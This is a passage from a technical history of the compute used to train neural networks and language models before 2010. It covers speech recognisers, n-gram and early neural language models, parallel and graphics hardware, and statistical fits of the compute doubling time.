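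SPRACH used both ordinary and recurrent networks. The recurrent networks had about 80,000 weights, a size limited by the memory of the machine that trained them, an array of 28 signal-processing chips. One pass through 142 hours of speech, at one frame every 16 milliseconds, takes 1.5 × 10¹³ operations for a network of this size. The recurrent part of the system had a word error rate of 27.2% by itself, compared with 29.7% for an ordinary network with about 30 times as many weights. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers had removed the upper half of the sound frequencies from the ordinary network's input so that the two would make different mistakes.

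A recurrent network running forwards receives only the current and earlier sounds, though the next sound often helps to identify the current one. SPRACH's researchers often trained one recurrent network to run forwards and another to run backwards, then combined their outputs. A bidirectional network has a forward half and a backward half that are trained together, and in a bidirectional LSTM both halves are LSTM networks. Running in both directions doubles the compute per frame if each half is as large as the forward-only network.

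OpenAI's chart includes an "RNN for Speech" from the 1990s and a "BiLSTM for Speech" from the 2000s, but OpenAI does not show how it calculated the compute for either. Epoch AI lists a bidirectional recurrent network from 1997 without a compute figure.

### "Size matters"

In the late 1990s, Dan Ellis and Nelson Morgan at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley measured how much a speech network improves with more weights and more data. Their work was part of the SPRACH effort, whose task was to transcribe American radio and television news. *Size matters* (Ellis and Morgan, 1999) used a simple network with a single hidden layer. The network took nine frames of sound as input and had 54 outputs representing phonetic categories.

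Ellis and Morgan (1999) trained speech recognition networks with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hidden units, training each size separately on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of a 74-hour training set. The error rate fell as the network and the training set grew together. For a fixed amount of training time, the best ratio was about 25 training patterns per weight, where a pattern is one frame with its neighbours. Doubling both the network and the data gave diminishing returns for the largest systems.

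These networks took in nine frames of 13 numbers each. With 117 inputs and 54 outputs, each hidden unit had 171 weights. The smallest network trained on the smallest set and the largest network trained on the largest set both had about 24 training patterns per weight. Doubling the network and the training set together therefore kept the experiment close to the best ratio, but quadrupled the compute each time.

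The experiment also shows that counting only the final run can miss much of a project's compute. All 16 runs together took 3.5 times the compute of the largest one, if they made the same number of passes. These runs were only part of the project, and Ellis (1998), in *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort*, mentions "scores of trainings" over six months.

Encouraged by this trend, the group tried a network with 8,000 hidden units on 142 hours of speech. This network and the two smaller ones below used 28 numbers per frame, so they have more weights per hidden unit. Ellis gives the training times and error rates, and the weight and operation counts can be calculated from the design.

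| Hidden units | Speech | Weights | Operations per pass | Training time | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | 0.6 million | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 hours | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 hours | 2.4 million | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 21 days | 31.6% |

Each step took about four times as much compute per pass and removed about a tenth of the errors. The last step overstates the benefit of size, because the 8,000-unit network also learned from better labels. An earlier comparison, in another of Ellis's 1998 talks, gave a similar result. Going from 200,000 to 800,000 weights and from 4 million to 16 million patterns took 16 times as much compute and reduced the error rate from about 40% to 33%.

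The special-purpose hardware was SPERT-II, a board built around a vector processor, which applies each instruction to many numbers at once. It used fixed-point arithmetic, so its operations were not strictly FLOP. From the first row to the second, compute per pass quadrupled but training time less than doubled, possibly because larger networks kept the hardware busier or because the group used more of it.

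For the largest run, Robinson and colleagues report about 10¹⁵ parameter updates over the 21 days. Each pass updates 2.4 million weights for each of the 32 million patterns, so the total corresponds to about 13 passes. At six operations per update, the run took 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. Most of the weights are in the first layer, which needs no error signals for its inputs, and leaving out the operations that would compute those signals reduces the count to 4.3 × 10¹⁵.

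This is more than a hundred times the 3.2 × 10¹³ for LSTM, the highest figure that Epoch AI lists for any system before 2000, and about 2,000 times the count for LeNet-5, which was published the same year as Ellis's talk. Epoch AI's database has no entry for the run, so a trend through the record-setting systems of the 1990s omits it, although the researchers documented its size unusually well.

Despite all this compute, the SPRACH system was less accurate than the one from the French laboratory LIMSI, which used a conventional HMM with Gaussians. On the first part of the official 1998 evaluation, SPRACH got 21.7% of words wrong and LIMSI got 13.8% wrong. Other groups had put effort into methods for adapting their models to each speaker, which SPRACH largely lacked.

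### How n-gram models count words

A speech recogniser also needs a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to come next and so helps to choose between phrases that sound alike. The n-gram model was the standard kind for almost three decades, largely because it was simple and needed little computation.

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. The basic trigram estimate in Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, is one count divided by another:

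probability of word 3 after words 1 and 2 = count of (word 1, word 2, word 3) ÷ count of (word 1, word 2)

If "of the" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "of the people" 20 times, the estimated probability of "people" after "of the" is 2%. Sequences that never occur in the text would get a probability of zero, although most of them are rare rather than impossible. Smoothing methods take a little probability from the sequences in the text and give it to the others. Many do this by backing off to a shorter context when the longer one has no match.

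Kneser-Ney smoothing, one of the best of these methods, also uses a different kind of count for shorter contexts. "Francisco" may be frequent in a text but nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after any other word. The method therefore counts the different words that come before "Francisco" instead of the times it occurs. In *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation*, Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues split the work into counting the sequences, adjusting the counts, dividing them to get probabilities, and blending the estimates from long and short contexts. Their program sorts the data between these steps, three times in all. Most of the work is reading, sorting and writing data, with only a few arithmetic operations per sequence.

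### Bengio's neural language model

An n-gram model cannot use the similarity between words, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" does not help it predict "A dog was running in a room". Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal built a neural network to solve this problem and first described it in 2000, in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent). The network represents each word by a list of 30 to 100 learned numbers, and words with similar uses end up with similar numbers. The lists for the last few words feed a hidden layer, and an output unit for each word in the vocabulary gives the probability that the word comes next.

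Nearly all of the compute goes into the output layer, because the network has to score every word in the vocabulary at each position in the text to produce probabilities that add up to 1.

Epoch AI lists the 2000 model at 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. In the larger experiment, the model had a vocabulary of 30,959 words and 120 hidden units, and training made about ten passes over 32 million words of Canadian parliamentary proceedings. If only the hidden units were connected to the outputs, the model had 3.8 million connections and its training compute comes to 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, close to the listed figure.

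The figure is less certain than this agreement suggests, because the paper does not specify whether the parliamentary run used either of two variations that would change the count. Some of the group's networks had direct connections from the word lists to the outputs, which would raise the count to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ with eight words of context and 100 numbers per word. The paper also describes a shortcut in which a trigram model picks a short list of likely words and the network scores only those. With a list of 1,000 words and no direct connections, the count would drop to 4 × 10¹⁴, less than a hundredth of the higher count.

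*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) is a longer and much more precise account. The larger run used 14 million words of Associated Press (AP) news, with a vocabulary of 17,964 words. The network had 60 hidden units and took five words of context, each represented by 100 numbers. Training made five passes through the text in about three weeks on 40 processors. Each processor handled about 450 of the output words. This division worked well because the output layer accounted for 99.7% of the calculation, and exchanging results took only a fifteenth of the running time.

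The AP network uses 10.1 million connections for each word of text. Training processed 70 million words at six operations per connection, for a total of 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 1.7 × 10¹⁵, about 40% of that. The paper's formula for the operations needed "to process a single training example" gives 11.9 million, and doubling that and multiplying by 70 million produces Epoch AI's figure. The formula covers only the weighted sums of the forward pass, so Epoch AI's figure probably leaves out the backward pass. For a smaller run on a collection of American texts, Epoch AI lists 1.3 × 10¹⁴, close to a full count of 1.6 × 10¹⁴.

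A hardware-time estimate would be too high for the AP run, which used 40 processors at 1.2 gigahertz for three weeks. At one multiplication and one addition per clock tick and 17% utilisation, they would have performed 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, seven times the operation count. Their actual utilisation was about 2.4%, similar to that of the machine that trained LeNet-5. Bengio and colleagues explain that memory access limited the processors' speed.

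Computing power also limited how well the network could learn. On the smaller collection, the researchers had to stop training after 10 to 20 passes because the network began to fit peculiarities of the text. On the AP news, they saw no sign of this problem after five passes, so further training might well have helped.

The group measured its models by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. On the AP news, the network reached 109 when combined with a trigram model, and the best n-gram model reached 117. Counting all sequences of up to five words in the same text takes about 70 million additions, so the network needed tens of millions of times as much arithmetic to lower perplexity by about 7%. Later methods greatly reduced the arithmetic needed. The 2003 paper already reports a technique that made training a variant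 of the network 100 times faster.

### Google's translation models of 2007

A translation program uses a language model to choose wording that reads naturally. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues built n-gram models at Google from up to 2 trillion words of text, with up to 300 billion different n-grams. They used Kneser-Ney smoothing for the smaller texts and introduced a much simpler method, Stupid Backoff, for the largest. Stupid Backoff uses the ratio of counts if the sequence occurred, and otherwise multiplies the score from a shorter context by a fixed factor. The scores don't add up to 1, so they are not true probabilities.

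Epoch AI lists the training compute of the Kneser-Ney model as 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, on 400 machines, and that of the Stupid Backoff model as 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, on 1,500 machines. The Stupid Backoff figure is three times that of AlexNet, which came five years later.

Both figures were almost certainly estimated from hardware and running time. According to Heafield and colleagues, training the Kneser-Ney model on 31 billion words took 400 machines two days. Dividing the listed figure by that machine time gives 1.1 × 10¹⁰ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per machine. At the same speed, 1,500 machines would perform 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in one day. The estimator therefore seems to have assumed that every machine ran at about this speed for the whole run.

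The machines cannot have performed anywhere near the listed number of operations, because building an n-gram model requires so little arithmetic. Google scaled Stupid Backoff to 1.8 trillion words. Counting all sequences of one to five words takes five additions per word, or 9 × 10¹² in total, which is about 1/150,000 of the listed figure. Sorting those sequences takes about 43 comparisons each. Counting every comparison as an operation would raise the total to only 4 × 10¹⁴, less than a thousandth of AlexNet's compute.

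Much of the machine time also went into moving data. As Heafield and colleagues point out, Google's system copied the data over the network three times at each stage, when one copy would have been enough. Their own program built a Kneser-Ney model from 126 billion words on a single machine in 2.8 days, using 5.4 days of processor time. Google's run had taken 800 machine-days for a quarter as much text, or about 600 times as much processing time per word. Newer hardware explains some of the difference, but the same kind of model clearly did not require 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

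There is still a case for putting the Google models on a chart, because they learned from data, they improved translation, and 1,500 machines for a day was an extraordinary amount of hardware in 2007. Neural network training also spends much of its time waiting for memory, as Bengio's did, but researchers can count a network's arithmetic and exclude the waiting. Most of the other figures in the table were calculated this way. Google's models could fairly appear on a chart of machine time, but a chart of arithmetic should put the larger one at about 10¹³ operations, near TD-Gammon. The choice has a large effect on the fitted trend, because the highest other entry before 2011, a 2010 recurrent language model from Johns Hopkins University, used 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

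## Parallel computers, special hardware and early graphics chips

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew about as fast as Moore's law before 2010. Part of the usual explanation is that each training run used a single machine, so the compute per run could grow only as fast as machines improved. The records are too incomplete to confirm this. In Epoch AI's table, the number of processors is missing for 117 of the 123 systems from before 2010. Of the other six, four used one processor, and two of Google's language models from 2007 used 400 and 1,500 machines.

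An entry can be blank even when the model was trained on more than one processor. The entry for the language model that Bengio's group trained on AP news is blank, although the run used 40 processors. The entry for a University of Toronto image classifier of April 2009 is also blank. This is probably the model in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009), which Alex Krizhevsky trained on several networked machines. The evidence therefore has to come from papers on particular machines, and these describe a good deal of parallel training.

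### Dividing a training run

Programmers can divide a training run by examples or by parts of the network. If they divide it by examples, each processor has a complete copy of the network and calculates the weight corrections for its own share of the training set. The processors then add up the corrections and apply the total to every copy. They exchange data only once per batch, the group of examples between two weight changes, but they cannot use the method of many 1980s programs, which changed the weights after every example.

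If programmers divide the network instead, each processor holds some of the units in every layer. All the processors work on the same example, so the weights can change after each example. But every processor needs the outputs of units on other processors, so the processors must exchange numbers at every layer for every example.

Fjerdingstad and Greve (1991), in *Parallelizing Feed-Forward Artificial Neural Networks on Transputers*, give a simple formula for the cost. Suppose a job takes one processor a time T, P processors share it evenly, and each also spends a time C on communication that does not shrink as processors are added:

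speed-up = T ÷ (T/P + C)

If T is 1,000 seconds and C is 10 seconds, 100 processors are 50 times as fast as one, and no number of processors can be 100 times as fast.

Fjerdingstad and Greve divided a neural network between 40 transputers, single-chip computers with four links for connecting them to each other, and compared the array's speed with that of a single transputer. With 40 units in each of three layers, each transputer had only one unit per layer to compute between exchanges of data, and the array was 12.5 times as fast. With 400 units per layer, it was 34.8 times as fast.

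Speed also depends on the route that data takes between processors. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, split NETtalk's training examples among the processors of an experimental IBM supercomputer, which had 566 of them. At first they connected the processors in a ring and passed every correction all the way round, which takes as many steps as there are processors. This version was fastest on 128 processors and ran at less than half that speed on 512. They then had each processor send its running total to the processor one place away, then two, four, eight and so on. This takes only nine steps for 512 processors, and the program kept getting faster as they added processors.

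### Connection updates per second

Researchers gave the speed of these programs in connection updates per second, also called weight updates per second or just connections per second:

speed = connections × examples processed ÷ time

Each connection counted covers both the forward and backward pass. The word "update" is misleading because the GF11 program changed its weights only once for every 12,022 examples.

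To convert connections per second into FLOP/s, Witbrock and Zagha count the usual six operations per connection, but only four in the first layer because it passes no error signal down. Their version of NETtalk had 60 hidden units and 13,826 connections, of which 11.5% were above the first layer, so the average is 4.23 operations per connection. With 356 processors, the GF11 handled 901 million connections per second, or 3.8 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, which is 54% of the peak speed of those processors.

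The original NETtalk experiment took about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations, which the GF11 could have performed in about seven seconds. In a day at that speed, it would have performed 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, ten times the highest figure Epoch AI lists for any system before 2000. But Witbrock and Zagha published benchmark timings and did not report training a system for that long.

The unit is easy to misread because some researchers also quoted speeds for the forward pass alone, which takes only two operations per connection. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues report 40 million weight updates per second in training and 180 million connections per second in the forward pass. Their table compares the 180 million with a training speed of 17 million for Warp, a parallel computer at Carnegie Mellon. This makes the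 CM-2 look more than ten times as fast as Warp, although it was 2.4 times as fast at training.

Even the figure of 40 million is an extrapolation to 65,536 processors from a run on 4,096, which reached 2.5 million. The program would have needed 1,024 training examples at a time to keep the larger machine busy, but the test task had only 64.

### Speeds on NETtalk

NETtalk became the standard benchmark, so its training speeds are available for many machines.

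| Machine | Million connections per second | Letters between weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge 32 minicomputer | 0.05 | One word, about 5 |
| Connection Machine CM-1, 16,384 processors | 2.6 | 1 |
| 30 transputers | 4.1 | 1 |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 7 | 1 |
| 40 transputers | 11.8 | 4,096 |
| Warp, 10 processors | 17 | 90 |
| GF11, 356 processors | 901 | 12,022 |

Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg wrote the CM-1 program, which gave every weight its own processor. NETtalk had fewer than 16,384 weights, so a larger machine would not have helped. On larger networks, the Connection Machine was nearly twice as fast as the Cray-2. According to *Network learning on the connection machine*, the main obstacle to going faster was communication between processors, not processor speed.

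Warp had ten processors in a row and cost about $350,000. Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (*Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, 1988) first divided the network, giving each processor a tenth of the units in every layer, but the processors spent too much time fetching weights from memory. In March 1988 the group began to divide the training examples among the processors instead. Nine processors held ten examples each, and the weights passed from one processor to the next, so each processor used a weight ten times when it arrived. The tenth processor added up the corrections and changed the weights.

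At 4.23 operations per connection, Warp sustained 72 million FLOP/s, or 72% of its peak. OpenAI usually assumes 17% for CPUs, so a hardware-time estimate using that figure would understate Warp's compute by a factor of four.

Pomerleau and colleagues also used Warp for real training runs. One road-following network had 105,084 connections, and they routinely trained it with 40 passes through about 50,000 simulated road images. The standard formula gives 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP for this training, which took about 3.5 hours on Warp.

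This is more than 100 times the count for ALVINN, from the same year, and seven times the count for the larger AT&T digit reader of 1989. Once the zip-code network's figure is corrected, no system in Epoch AI's table used as much compute until TD-Gammon in 1992. The table has no entry for the road network, so it leaves out a parallel run that used far more compute than the systems it lists for the late 1980s.

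### Faster machines, slower learning

Dividing the work by examples requires large batches, and on NETtalk large batches slowed learning. Fjerdingstad and Greve trained the network on 50,000 word presentations with different batch sizes. An untrained network had a total squared error of about 22,600. Training reduced this error to 675 when the weights changed after every word, but only to 3,045 with batches of 90 letters and 4,770 with batches of 190.

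The 30 transputers changed the network's weights after every letter. With Warp's batch size of 90, the network needed about four times as many words to become equally accurate at choosing sounds. Dividing Warp's 17 million connections per second by four gives 4.3 million, almost the same as the transputers' speed. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that the speed of 512 GF11 processors would fall from 1,231 million connections per second to about 180 million if they exchanged corrections after every 512 letters.

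The extra presentations of training examples require more arithmetic, so they count as training compute. Two networks of equal ability could therefore differ fourfold in training compute just because one was trained in parallel.

Large batches slow learning more on some tasks than on others. When Witbrock trained recurrent networks for speech, updating the weights after every example left the error stuck at a plateau, but adding up the corrections first avoided this. Fjerdingstad and Greve suggest that large batches may slow learning less on other tasks than on NETtalk, though they found few reports of this.

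### Why these machines stayed rare

Parallel machines took a lot of work to program. Witbrock and Zagha's first attempt at a routine typically ran at less than half the best possible speed. The GF11's processors couldn't divide or calculate exponentials, so the program had to look up values of the S-shaped curve in a table. A program written for one machine was of little use on another, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that writing an efficient version often required rethinking the algorithm.

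The hardware could also be unreliable. In August 1989, only 356 of the GF11's processors worked well enough for training, and its disks did not work. The timings on 512 processors are genuine, but the faults made the program's results wrong.

Purpose-built neural computers were meant to offer more speed at a lower price but had their own restrictions. McCartor, in *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip*, reports a simulated speed of 2.4 billion connection updates per second for eight chips on one board. The chips updated the weights after every example, which avoided the slow learning of large batches. However, they stored weights as 16-bit integers, and users had to keep every weight between −8 and 8.

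Ordinary processors kept improving without any effort from the people who trained networks. The single processor that trained LeNet-5 in 1998 had four times Warp's peak speed. LeNet-5's training ran at only about 12 million operations per second, a sixth of what Warp had sustained ten years earlier, but it did not need a $350,000 machine. A few groups still used special hardware, including the Berkeley group that trained the largest speech networks of the 1990s.

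### Graphics chips before 2010

David Steinkraus and two colleagues argued in 2005 that special hardware for machine learning usually failed because it was expensive, had poor software and quickly became obsolete. They proposed graphics chips instead, because every PC already had one. Their small, fully connected network ran just over three times as fast on a graphics chip as on a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4.

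A year later, Kumar Chellapilla and two colleagues at Microsoft found that a graphics chip ran convolutional networks 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as a straightforward program on an ordinary processor. But when they rewrote the ordinary program to use an optimised library for multiplying matrices, it became 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, and the graphics chip was only about a third faster than this version.

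*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reported much larger gains in training deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. An Nvidia GTX 280, a graphics card with 240 small cores, trained them 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core 3.16-gigahertz processor running an optimised library. The largest gains were on the largest layers.

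Raina and colleagues kept the chip's cores busy with batches of only 192 examples, because the chip split the arithmetic for each update into thousands of small tasks. Moving data was still slow, so they kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent new examples in large blocks.

For each example, a layer computes its hidden units, reconstructs the input from them, and computes the hidden units again. The program then changes the weights according to the difference between the original and the reconstruction. These steps take about ten operations per weight. The largest layer in the speed test had 45 million weights and took 29 minutes per million examples, so the card sustained about 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The dual-core processor sustained about 3.6 × 10⁹, a small fraction of its peak even with the optimised library, so part of the 72-fold gain reflects a slow baseline.

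Raina and colleagues report a gain of 5 to 15 times over previous methods for sparse coding, which describes each image as a mixture of a few learned patterns. The gain comes from both a new algorithm and the new hardware. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure as the initial gain from moving deep learning to graphics chips, but it applies only to sparse coding.

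Epoch AI lists the deep belief network at 1.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is consistent with training the largest network, with nearly 100 million weights, on one million examples. The figure may be too low. Raina and colleagues say that training a network of this size took about a day. If that took only 1.0 × 10¹⁵ operations, the card ran at less than a twentieth of the speed it reached on the 45-million-weight layer. The largest network used many small matrices, which the card processes less efficiently, but this may not explain the whole difference.

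### Where the single-machine claim holds

The claim is accurate for most well-known neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s. NETtalk, the AT&T digit readers and TD-Gammon, for example, all trained on minicomputers or workstations. The claim is less accurate for the period's largest runs. Samuel had already run his checkers program on up to four IBM 704s at once, though perhaps not for a single learning run.

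Before he used the GF11, Witbrock trained networks to recognise spoken digits on a Convex C-1, a small supercomputer. A typical run took about a week, which comes to about 5 × 10¹² operations at the speed the Convex reached on NETtalk. That is twice the count for LeNet-5, which came nine years later.

After 2000, the claim fails for most of the largest runs. Epoch AI's table lists nine systems from before 2010 that used at least 10¹⁵ FLOP. Google's two language models and the AP news model each ran on many processors. Raina's deep belief network and three University of Bonn image networks used graphics chips, so they fit the claim only in that the chip was inside one computer. The table gives no processor count for the other two. The largest run before 2010 listed in the table with a single processor is a 2006 image-recognition system from New York University, at 7.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

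## How fast training compute grew, and how firm the figure is

According to published analyses, which combine estimates for individual systems, training compute doubled on average about every 20 to 24 months before 2010. Almost every reasonable change to the data leaves that average roughly the same, but the evidence that compute grew steadily at that rate is much weaker.

### From a straight line to a doubling time

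Steady doubling forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. To measure its pace, an analyst takes the logarithm of each system's training compute, plots it against the publication date and fits a line:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × year

The usual method, least squares, chooses a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Because these distances are measured in logarithms of compute, a system with ten times the compute the line predicts adds as much to the sum as one with a tenth of it, whatever their dates.

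The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. One doubling is 0.301 orders of magnitude, so:

doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 ÷ b = 3.61 ÷ b

A slope of 0.17 gives 21 months. Small changes in the slope matter, since 0.15 gives 24 months and 0.20 gives 18.

Analysts usually report two measures of how well the line fits. The first, R², is the share of the variation in the logarithms that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 if every point lies on the line. The second is a 95% interval for the doubling time, which Sevilla and colleagues calculate by bootstrapping. They draw systems at random from their dataset, allowing repeats, until they have as many as they started with, and then refit the line. They do this 1,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times.

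### The published fits

OpenAI estimates that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. It gives no uncertainty interval and warns that "it's difficult to draw a strong conclusion from this data alone".

The caution is justified, because OpenAI's chart has no system between the perceptron of 1959 and NETtalk in 1987, so the growth rate for the first 28 years depends on one early figure. Epoch AI's compute figures give a doubling time of 24 months from the Mark I Perceptron to NETtalk, but 62 months from the simulated perceptrons of 1960 to NETtalk. The two perceptron entries describe the same kind of machine from about the same time, and much of the gap between them probably comes from differences in what the estimators counted.

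Sevilla and colleagues have more systems and report the fits in full.

| Data | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16–31 months | 0.77 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 16–25 months | 0.83 |
| Record-setting systems, 1952–2009 | 10 | 19.9 months | 14–30 months | 0.83 |

A record-setting system is one that used more training compute than every earlier system in the dataset. Sevilla and colleagues advise against relying on fits to these systems, since a few projects that used unusually large amounts of compute can dominate the fits. But they also say in a footnote that the most compute-intensive systems arguably deserve the most attention, because they are the most likely to advance the field. For the period before 2010, fitting only record-setting systems instead of all systems makes little difference to the average growth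 rate.

The same paper gives the doubling time as roughly 20 months in its abstract and 18 months in its conclusion. The 18 may be a rounding error. The paper's tables round the slope from 0.17 to 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, and a slope of 0.2 gives a doubling time of 18 months (3.61 ÷ 0.2). The paper also prints two intervals for the same 19 systems, 17.0 to 29.3 months and 16.2 to 31.3. They could come from separate bootstrap runs, which would differ slightly because the draws are random.

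Both intervals are wide. Over 57 years, doubling every 31 months multiplies compute by about 4 million, while doubling every 16 months multiplies it by about 7 trillion. The range includes both the 18-month and 24-month versions of Moore's law, but the fit rules out the yearly doubling that Moore described in 1965.

### How much the endpoints matter

A doubling time can also be estimated from just two systems. The ratio of their compute figures gives the number of doublings, and dividing the time between the systems by that number gives the doubling time. This method is crude, but it clearly shows how much each figure affects the result. The table below uses the compute figures and dates that Epoch AI lists.

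| From | To | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I Perceptron, 1957 | Deep belief network on a graphics chip, 2009 | 30.4 | 21 months |
| Samuel's checkers program, 1959 | Deep belief network on a graphics chip, 2009 | 21.2 | 28 months |
| Mark I Perceptron, 1957 | Google's larger language model, 2007 | 40.9 | 15 months |
| Samuel's checkers program, 1959 | Google's larger language model, 2007 | 31.6 | 18 months |

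The 21 months in the top row match the published fit almost exactly, but only because of the choice of systems. The figure for Samuel's program is over 600 times the perceptron's, although the table dates it only two and a half years later. Starting from Samuel's program instead of the perceptron removes nine doublings.

The figure for Google's model measures machine time rather than arithmetic. A more realistic count for the model is about 10¹³ operations, which lengthens the doubling time of training compute between the perceptron and Google's model from 15 months to 25.

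### Refitting the current table

Epoch AI's table now has compute figures for 62 systems from before 2010, compared with 19 in the published fit. A new least-squares fit to the table's rounded figures for all 62 gives a doubling time of 20.5 months, with a 95% interval of about 17.5 to 25 months and an R² of 0.69. DataHub, which hosts a copy of the data, says the compute used by the typical model before 2010 grew by a factor of about 1.5 each year, which also works out to a doubling time of 20.5 months. Both figures come from the same data, so their agreement only confirms the arithmetic.

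The interval is narrower than the published one because it is based on more systems, but those systems are widely scattered around the line. The typical distance from the line is 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 70, and 16 of the 62 systems are further away than that. A 2008 graph neural network, a design for data about connected objects, used about 120,000 times less compute than the line predicts for its date. Google's larger model used about 13,000 times more than the line predicts.

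The interval should also be a little wider than calculated, because the calculation treats the 62 figures as independent. Eleven of them come from only five publications, including three from the University of Bonn group and two identical ones for NETtalk. Epoch AI's guide provides a way to exclude the smaller models in a family from statistical analysis, so that one design does not count several times.

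Despite the scatter, the average is stable under quite large changes to the data.

| Data | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All figures as listed | 62 | 20.5 months |
| Without Theseus | 61 | 21.4 months |
| Without Google's two models | 60 | 21.7 months |
| Without Theseus or Google's two models | 59 | 22.9 months |
| Ten earliest figures all divided by ten | 62 | 18.4 months |
| Ten earliest figures all multiplied by ten | 62 | 23.2 months |

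An error in a single system's figure has little effect on the doubling time. The figure for the 1989 zip-code network is 23 times too high, but correcting it changes the doubling time by less than a tenth of a month. This is because the network is close to the average date of the 62 systems, late 1990, and an error there moves the whole trend line slightly up or down without changing its slope.

Theseus has the most influence on the trend because it is the earliest system by seven years. It is also the hardest to date consistently. InfoQ (2022), reporting on the analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, dates the start of the trend to Theseus in 1952, while Epoch AI now lists Theseus under 1950. Moving it by two years changes the estimated doubling time by less than a tenth of a month.

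Errors that push the estimates for many early systems in the same direction are a greater concern. The estimates for several systems from 1959 and 1960 are probably based on machine time, which can give a much higher figure than counting arithmetic operations. The last two rows of the table roughly show the effect. Sevilla and colleagues randomly adjust each estimate independently, so the adjustments largely cancel and their interval does not cover an error shared across many estimates.

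### A flat stretch and a surge

The least-squares fit gives an average growth rate, but growth does not appear to have been steady. Seven of the nine systems from 1957 to 1966 lie above the line through Epoch AI's figures, 15 of the 17 from 1975 to 1991 lie below it, and 14 of the 18 from 2000 to 2009 lie above it. If growth had been steady, systems above and below the line would be mixed throughout the period. A curve that runs below the line in the middle of the period and above it at both ends would fit these points better.

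The highest figures follow the same pattern. Three systems from 1959 and 1960 each took between about 4 × 10⁸ and 7 × 10⁸ operations to train. The two demonstrations of back-propagation in 1986 took 3.9 × 10⁸ and 6.7 × 10⁸. The record of 7.2 × 10⁸, set in March 1960, stood for more than 27 years, until NETtalk in June 1987.

Growth then becomes very fast. The leading figure rises from 6.7 × 10⁸ in October 1986 to 6.3 × 10¹⁵ for Bengio's neural language model in November 2000, which is 23 doublings in 14 years, or one about every seven months. The compute for Bengio's model is uncertain, and the doubling time is nine months with the lowest plausible count and six and a half with the highest. Sevilla and colleagues find a doubling time of 5.7 months for ordinary-sized systems after 2010, the period usually described as the acceleration.

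The rise would be even steeper if the calculation ended with the largest Berkeley speech network, which the table omits. That network used about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations in 1998, which gives a doubling about every six months.

Without Google's two models, the leading figure rises slowly again after 2000. The next system above Bengio's is the Johns Hopkins language model of September 2010, at 5.4 × 10¹⁶, a ninefold increase in ten years. With Google's models included at their listed values, the rise continues until 2007. The trend after 2000 therefore depends on whether compute is counted as arithmetic or as machine time.

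Comparing leading figures exaggerates the contrast because they are the extremes of each period. Separate fits to all the systems in each period are a fairer test. The early fit leaves out Theseus, whose figure does not measure arithmetic.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1986 | 14 | 63 months | 26 months to no growth at all |
| 1987–2009 | 47 | 15 months | 12–21 months |

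The early figures are compatible with no growth. Even the fastest rate in their interval, a doubling every 26 months, is slower than the published average. The later rate is faster than that average, though the slow end of its interval just reaches the average. Without Google's models, the later doubling time is 17 months. After 1986, training compute grew more slowly for the typical system than for the leading one, partly because researchers continued to publish influential work with very small networks.

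Two lines, divided at 1987, fit the figures from 1957 on better than a single line. If that date had been chosen in advance, chance would produce an improvement this large about once in 200 cases. But the date comes from looking at the data, so the evidence is weaker than that. Including the mouse Theseus weakens it further, because the early doubling time shortens to 36 months and chance would then produce the improvement about once in 25 cases.

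Neither of the two published analyses discusses a flat stretch. Sevilla and colleagues describe compute as "astonishingly regular over time" and treat the years before 2010 as one era of slow growth. With only 19 systems, they would have struggled to separate two phases. However, adding seven systems from 2010 and 2011 shortens the doubling time from 21.3 to 19.6 months, which may indicate faster growth towards the end.

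OpenAI says that AI winters and periods of excitement had only a small effect on training compute. Its chart cannot support this for the first winter, in the 1970s, because it includes no system from that decade. Epoch AI's table doesn't cover those years much better, but the data it has give little support to the idea that growth was steady through them. OpenAI's claim fits the data well for the second winter, which began in the late 1980s, just as the largest training compute figures began to climb quickly.

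### Could missing systems explain the flat stretch?

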